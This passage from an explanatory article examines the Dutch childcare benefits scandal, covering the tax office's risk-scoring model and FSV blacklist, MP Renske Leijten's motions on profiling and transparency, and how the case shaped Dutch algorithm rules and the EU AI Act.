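The ministry replied that a high score did not always lead to a check. That objection fails because, according to the figures of April 2022, the people officials had checked were also mostly poor and single. The ministry also argued that demography explained part of the pattern, since people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments. This explanation is limited, because the model was built to predict errors, not the size of a debt. The ministry conceded that it could not rule out bias.

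### What happened after selection

Being selected did not in itself reduce a parent's benefit. To find out what happened after selection, the benefits office had its staff examine 2,400 old files under the supervision of two professors. It published the *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* in December 2024. Half of the files came from the model and half from checks that the office had started for other reasons. For childcare benefit, the comparison group was parents the office had picked only because their benefit was high.

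The study found no sign that officials had treated the cases selected by the model more harshly. Among childcare files, staff had telephoned the parent or a third party in 96 of 600 cases from the model and 77 of 600 in the comparison group. When parents did not send everything the office had asked for, officials sent a reminder in 71 of 221 cases from the model and 14 of 197 in the comparison group. The main difference in the other direction was that parents selected by the model more often received a flag that sent every later change to an official for checking, in 233 of 600 cases against 186 in the comparison group.

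The sample cannot show whether the model's selections lost their benefit more often, because the researchers deliberately drew equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased benefits from both groups. It also includes only people whom the office had checked. The comparison failed altogether for rent benefit, which accounted for more than 70 per cent of the model's selections. For the comparison group, the researchers had chosen tenants whom officials had flagged after an earlier check. Because that check was so recent, officials had requested information in only 12 of those 600 cases, compared with 423 of the 600 selected by the model.

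Being treated equally did not mean that parents were treated well. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of all applications that the model had selected. In the childcare sample, 67 parents whose applications the model had selected objected or asked for a review, and 46 succeeded. Officials also gave the intent or gross negligence label in 3,085 of about 26,000 childcare cases after the model had selected them. The study had no equivalent figure for its comparison group.

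The parliamentary enquête focused more on the selection itself. Its report criticised inadequate technology and the lack of statistically relevant indicators and of any statistical correction for bias. It also found that the office had confused the risk of an error with the risk of fraud, and had spread scores based on unlawfully processed data. In the committee's view, the model had led to unequal treatment and stigma. The file study does not contradict this, since it did not examine whether anyone should have been selected.

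### How much of the scandal the model explains

Of the more than 80,000 people in the final count of those selected, about 5,500, or 7 per cent, had also been recognised as victims of the benefits scandal by January 2024. That is equal to about one in eight of the 43,753 parents recognised by the end of 2025. This second share is rough because the two counts are almost two years apart, but most recognised victims do not appear to have been selected by the model.

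The office was already demanding full repayment in 2009, four years before the model existed. The CAF team mostly found parents through the childcare providers it was investigating. In December 2021 the ministry told the House that this team had not used the model. It had to correct this four months later, after questions from journalists revealed that a screening team involved in starting CAF investigations had received the risk scores, according to the Ministerie van Financiën. The office had also used scores to choose addresses for joint inspections with other agencies. These uses connect the model more closely to the fraud hunt, but they do not show that a score triggered the CAF 11 case.

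In the file study, leaving aside files chosen because the parent was a recognised victim, 146 of the 500 childcare parents selected by the self-learning model had been recognised as victims. So had 145 of the 500 in the comparison group, which a crude rule had picked out for high benefits. This suggests that the checks themselves were dangerous, however parents were selected for them. The model contributed by sending poor, single and foreign parents into those checks far more often than others.

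### The blacklist

The FSV was a separate system in which officials registered established fraud, suspicions of fraud and requests for information from other authorities. It covered taxes as well as benefits, and it held data on health, nationality and criminal matters. The Data Protection Authority found that it contained entries on at least 244,273 people and 30,000 businesses between November 2013 and February 2020. Hundreds of those listed were minors.

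The register had no automatic link to the risk model, but staff connected the two by hand. They put about half of the people whom the benefits office had registered in the FSV on a "supervision list", and an official examined every application or change these people made. The results of these checks then became training examples for the model. The ministry could not explain why some people were put on the supervision list and others were not.

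According to Leijten, who had traced the FSV with two journalists, an internal privacy assessment had already called it a blacklist and rated its use as very risky. The tax administration switched the FSV off on 27 February 2020, shortly before the journalists published, and Leijten was sure the coming publication was the reason.

In April 2022 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the minister 3.7 million euros. According to its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022), the tax administration had no legal basis for the register and had never clearly defined its purpose. It had stored incorrect information, kept data too long and protected them poorly. It had also passed data to other government bodies and private parties. The minister accepted the facts and the violations.

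People on the list waited a long time for an explanation. In February 2021 Leijten told the House about a man who had asked in August whether he was in the FSV. Almost six months later, at 11:59 p.m. on a Friday, he received an unsigned letter saying that the administration had not yet found out. She wanted everyone who asked to get an answer within a week. By April 2022 about 200,000 people had received a letter about their registration, but only half had learned why they were registered.

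Compensation took even longer. In June 2022 the tax administration was still working on a compensation scheme for the FSV. By December 2024 the government had not decided whether to offer anything to people the risk model had selected.

The administration also announced in the letters that it would destroy the list once the investigations were over. Leijten asked the government to transfer it to the National Archives instead, for researchers and for the people on it, who might still have questions years later. Her request was in tension with the regulator's finding that the state had already kept the data too long. But many people still did not know why they were on the list, and destroying it could remove their last chance of finding out.

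## What Leijten proposed and which Dutch and European rules changed

Leijten made the request about the blacklist in the archive lecture of November 2021, along with broader proposals for a more open government. The most ambitious was a public register of government documents, modelled on those of Norway and Britain. It would list existing memos, studies and decisions, and anyone who asked for one would receive it without an official first judging whether release was desirable. Some papers would stay secret, but officials could no longer withhold documents as "personal policy views", an exemption in the freedom of information law that Leijten said had become a way to cover things up.

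With such a register, the interrogation committee could have checked for itself whether it had received everything. Leijten also thought that tens of thousands of families might have been spared if the House had known about the state lawyer's 2009 advice on the all-or-nothing rule. That is plausible because the advice would have helped members challenge the minister who told them a year later that the law left no room for leniency. But a register lists only what officials have written down and filed, so it would have missed the Palmen memo and whatever Rutte's department settled orally. Officials might write down even less if they expected every memo to become public. Leijten rejected as nonsense the argument that they need privacy to speak freely.

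Leijten also wanted the House to have its own researchers, so that it would not have to rely on accountants such as PwC or on inquiries that a ministry commissions into its own policy. Such an inquiry may be sound, but the ministry will struggle to answer doubts about the inquiry's independence. Her third proposal was to publish privacy impact assessments routinely. The one on the FSV, for example, had been an internal document.

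The Open Government Act took effect in May 2022 and requires public bodies to publish several kinds of documents without waiting for a request. Leijten had little to do with it, since members of GroenLinks and D66 had started work on it a decade earlier. Their original bill included a document register, which they dropped after public bodies warned about the cost.

### Motions on profiling and algorithms

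In a February 2021 debate recorded by the Tweede Kamer, Leijten told two state secretaries that she could go on tabling motions for ever but had no sense that they made any impression. The House had just passed two important ones. Marijnissen had asked the government to clean up contaminated data, risk models and the use of nationality throughout the public sector, and Jesse Klaver of GroenLinks had extended this to ethnicity and place of birth. Two years later the government was still reporting on its progress, in the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023).

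In March 2022, Leijten made her most far-reaching proposal, a motion for the government to stop profiling people without a specific suspicion until it had cleaned up its data and put the profiles through a human rights assessment. Van Huffelen, by then state secretary for digital affairs, called this too big a step, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Digitale overheid, datagebruik en algoritmen, digitale identiteit* (2022). Leijten asked for a guarantee that no ministry was still using unlawful risk models, but Van Huffelen could not give one because the ministries were still investigating. Leijten answered that the principle should change from "yes, provided that" to "no, unless".

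The House rejected the motion, with D66, the VVD, the Christian Democrats and the PVV among those against, according to the Tweede Kamer's voting record. Yet a year earlier a wide majority had called for an end to discriminatory algorithms as soon as possible, Computable reported. Members disagreed over whether a profile could stay in use until somebody proved that it discriminated.

These are the main motions on digital government that Leijten tabled in 2022 and 2023. The votes come from the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Hoofdlijnendebat Digitale zaken* and *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2023).

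| Tabled | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Suspend profiling without a specific suspicion | Rejected |
| March 2022 | Always offer a usable alternative to new digital services | Adopted |
| June 2022 | Set out the values that should govern the state's use of digital technology (with Don Ceder) | Adopted |
| March 2023 | End the blanket exemption for law enforcement in the algorithm register | Adopted after amendment |
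| March 2023 | Equip the Data Protection Authority to supervise how algorithms work and are used | Rejected |

The amended motion of 2023 was Leijten's most concrete success. The government had opposed the first version because suspects could exploit full disclosure. Under the new text, an agency may keep an algorithm out of the register to protect an investigation, but it has to give reasons and let the regulator inspect the algorithm.

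Proposals that the House adopted were not always carried out quickly. In May 2022 the House asked for a list of all the projects, laws and algorithms that had come out of a ministerial committee on fraud. Leijten was still waiting for it ten months later, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2023).

Leijten did not support every proposal against discriminatory algorithms. In July 2022 the SP voted against a motion for a thorough, independent investigation of such algorithms in government. Leijten agreed with its reasoning but said the research and the clean-up were already under way. This seems inconsistent with her complaints about ministries that investigate themselves. In March she had also co-signed a motion for an external check on the same clean-up. The July motion would have failed even with the SP's votes.

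### Why the government keeps selecting by risk

In the Directoraat-Generaal Digitalisering en Overheidsorganisatie's *Kamerbrief motie-Kathmann/Six Dijkstra over burgers altijd informeren als er (deels) geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2025), the government explained that agencies cannot examine every file, so they need some way to decide which ones to check. It said that good selection spares honest people needless checks and can catch mistakes early.

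The last point matters for benefits that the state pays in advance. If a parent receives 300 euros a month too much, they owe 600 euros if a check finds the error after two months and 3,600 euros if it takes a year.

The government also relies on advice from the Data Protection Authority that selecting someone for a check is not in itself an automated decision, provided that a person makes a meaningful judgment before anything happens to the citizen. The authority thinks a routine check that people can expect will not usually affect them much. Checks by the benefits office did affect people a lot, but Leijten's pause would have spared them those checks only if the office had not selected them in some other way.

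### The Dutch rules

Klaver's motion of January 2021 also led to the algorithm register, a public website on which agencies describe the algorithms they use. In March 2023 it had 109 entries. Van Huffelen wanted agencies to fill it voluntarily first, and the House rejected a motion to make registration of all high-risk algorithms compulsory that year. But Computable reported that a large majority supported a narrower motion by Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of D66. It would oblige central government to register new high-risk algorithms and put them through a human rights assessment.

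In February 2025, Ergin said that agencies had registered only 4 per cent of their algorithms, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2025). The government hoped to fill the register by the end of that year. In November 2025, the responsible ministry was still "encouraging" agencies to publish. Agencies may leave out indicators that fraudsters could exploit, but must be able to justify the omission.

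The human rights assessment, known by its Dutch abbreviation IAMA, is a questionnaire for agencies about an algorithm's purpose, data, effects and consequences for fundamental rights. In 2022 the House passed a motion by Kauthar Bouchallikh of GroenLinks that asked the government to make the assessment compulsory before agencies use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them, and to publish the results where possible. The motion was close to Leijten's own proposal on impact assessments. Van Huffelen considered it dealt with because ministries were making agreements among themselves. Bouchallikh objected in the Tweede Kamer's *Hoofdlijnendebat Digitale zaken* that the House had asked for an obligation.

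Since 2023, a unit at the Data Protection Authority has coordinated several regulators' supervision of algorithms, but it did not become the general algorithm inspectorate that Leijten wanted. Van Huffelen opposed her motion, arguing that the authority already supervised algorithms under privacy law and was getting more money.

General administrative law has been the slowest to change. In 2021 the Council of State advised that people should always be able to learn what information an automated decision is based on. Leijten complained in June 2022 that the cabinet had not replied after a year. In April 2023 the House unanimously asked the government to strengthen people's position when an algorithm leads to a wrong decision. The government held a public consultation, and in November 2025 it was still examining whether the law needed to change.

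In March 2025, the House unanimously passed a motion calling for agencies to tell people when risk selection has led to a decision about them, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2025). The government agrees that such decisions must mention the selection. It does not know whether agencies can also explain why the system selected a particular person, and promised a progress report before the summer of 2026.

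It also wants to start with systems that look for fraud and other irregularities, and give lower priority to those that correct mistakes. But the benefits office had confused the two, and the Directoraat-Generaal Digitalisering en Overheidsorganisatie concedes that they are often hard to tell apart in practice.

### Discrimination without machine learning

Until 2023 the student finance agency DUO used a much simpler profile to look for abuse of the higher grant for students who live away from their parents. It gave higher scores to vocational students, younger students and those living close to their parents. Staff used the scores to help decide whom to visit at home.

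The profile contained no information about origin. But students with a migration background more often take vocational courses and live near their parents, so DUO checked them more often. PwC investigated for the education ministry, and in March 2024 the minister acknowledged indirect discrimination and apologised. The government later set aside 61 million euros to repay more than 10,000 students.

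DUO was not the only case. Bouchallikh told the House in 2022 that 158 municipalities had used a discriminatory scorecard over a fifteen-year period to select welfare recipients for fraud checks.

Machine learning can make the same problem harder to see. A. T. H. van der Linden's *Risicoprofilering via nieuwe technologieën* uses invented tax data to show how two harmless-looking facts can reveal a person's origin when a model combines them. The time since someone was first registered with a municipality roughly equals their age if they were born in the Netherlands, but is much shorter if they immigrated. The benefits office's "age of citizen number" could reveal origin in much the same way.

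Van der Linden explains that an agency needs data on the characteristic it may not use in order to find such proxies. It trains a separate model to predict that characteristic, such as migration background, from the other variables, and checks which of them predict it. Removing nationality and ethnicity from risk models, as Klaver's motion demanded, therefore does not prove that the models treat people equally. An agency that deletes the data altogether can no longer test whether they do.

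### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Its developer must check the training data for bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. The authority using it must do four further things:

- assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use;
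- register its use in an EU database, with a summary of that assessment;
- tell people that it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them;
- explain, on request, the system's role in a decision that significantly affects someone.

It is less certain that these rules would have covered the childcare model. The model was almost certainly AI, because it learned from past cases, but it did not itself decide who was eligible. The Dutch government says only that risk selection tools "can" fall into the high-risk category. It is also unclear whether the right to an explanation would apply, because an agency could argue that it based its decision on the official's check and not on the score.

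DUO's profile would probably fall outside the Act. The Act covers systems that infer from their input how to produce a prediction, recommendation or decision, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. A points system counts as AI if software learns the points from data, but not if officials choose them. The Dutch register is broader because it also has a category for "impactful algorithms" that are not high-risk AI. Equality law already applied to both AI and non-AI systems when DUO and the benefits office broke it.

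The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. The delay weakens the argument Van Huffelen made in 2023, when she advised the House to follow the European rules rather than make registration compulsory.

### How far the scandal shaped the Act

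The Dutch case often appears as the reason for the Act's rules on benefits. The legislative history supports this only in part.

| Rule | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for assessing public benefits are high-risk | Yes | Yes, for "essential" benefits |
| Data checks and human oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Registration | By the developer | Also by public authorities that use the system |
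| Fundamental rights impact assessment | No | Yes |
| Duty to inform people about high-risk systems | No | Yes |
| Right to an explanation | No | Yes |

The first draft already contained the most important rule for benefits. The draft came out three months after the Dutch cabinet resigned and six months before Amnesty published *Xenophobic Machines*. The Commission may have had the scandal in mind, but that cannot be inferred from the dates.

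The scandal more plausibly influenced later changes to the AI Act. Amnesty's report called for a binding human rights assessment before governments use such systems, effective oversight, and a ban on using nationality and ethnicity in fraud risk scores. In June 2022, members of the European Parliament formally asked the Commission about the childcare scandal, institutional racism and algorithms. A year later, the Parliament added the impact assessment, the duty to inform and the right to an explanation to its version of the Act. But more than a hundred civil society organisations had already asked for an impact assessment in late 2021, and they had many examples besides the Dutch scandal. The final Act does not include the ban on nationality data.

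An earlier Dutch case concerned SyRI, a system that linked government data on work, benefits, taxes, debts and housing to flag people who might be committing fraud. On 5 February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind it for violating the right to private life. The state had kept the risk model secret, so neither the people concerned nor the court could test how it worked. The court warned that SyRI could discriminate, partly because the government had used it only in poor neighbourhoods, but did not find that it had done so. The state did not appeal.

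The demand that governments disclose their risk models is at least as likely to have come from the SyRI ruling as from the childcare scandal. The ruling came a year before the cabinet fell and two weeks before the Commission published its first plans for regulating AI. It gave campaigners a legal precedent, while the details of the childcare model did not come out until late 2021. The scandal had tens of thousands of victims and brought down a government, which made the subject much harder for politicians to ignore.

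The scandal influenced the Dutch position in Brussels. In July 2022 the House passed a motion by Stephan van Baarle of DENK, supported by the SP, asking the government to press for specific anti-discrimination clauses in EU law. In March 2023 Van Huffelen said the cabinet had worked to make the AI Act good enough to prevent a repetition of the "terrible situations" at the tax administration.

Leijten's part in the EU's AI Act was indirect. She helped to bring out the facts that others later used in Brussels, but none of the Act's provisions can be traced to one of her motions. She was more closely linked to the Dutch changes, though the motions that started the algorithm register and the clean-up were in the names of Klaver and Marijnissen. The change most clearly attributable to her is the narrower exemption from the register for law enforcement, though agencies were still joining the register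 largely by choice.
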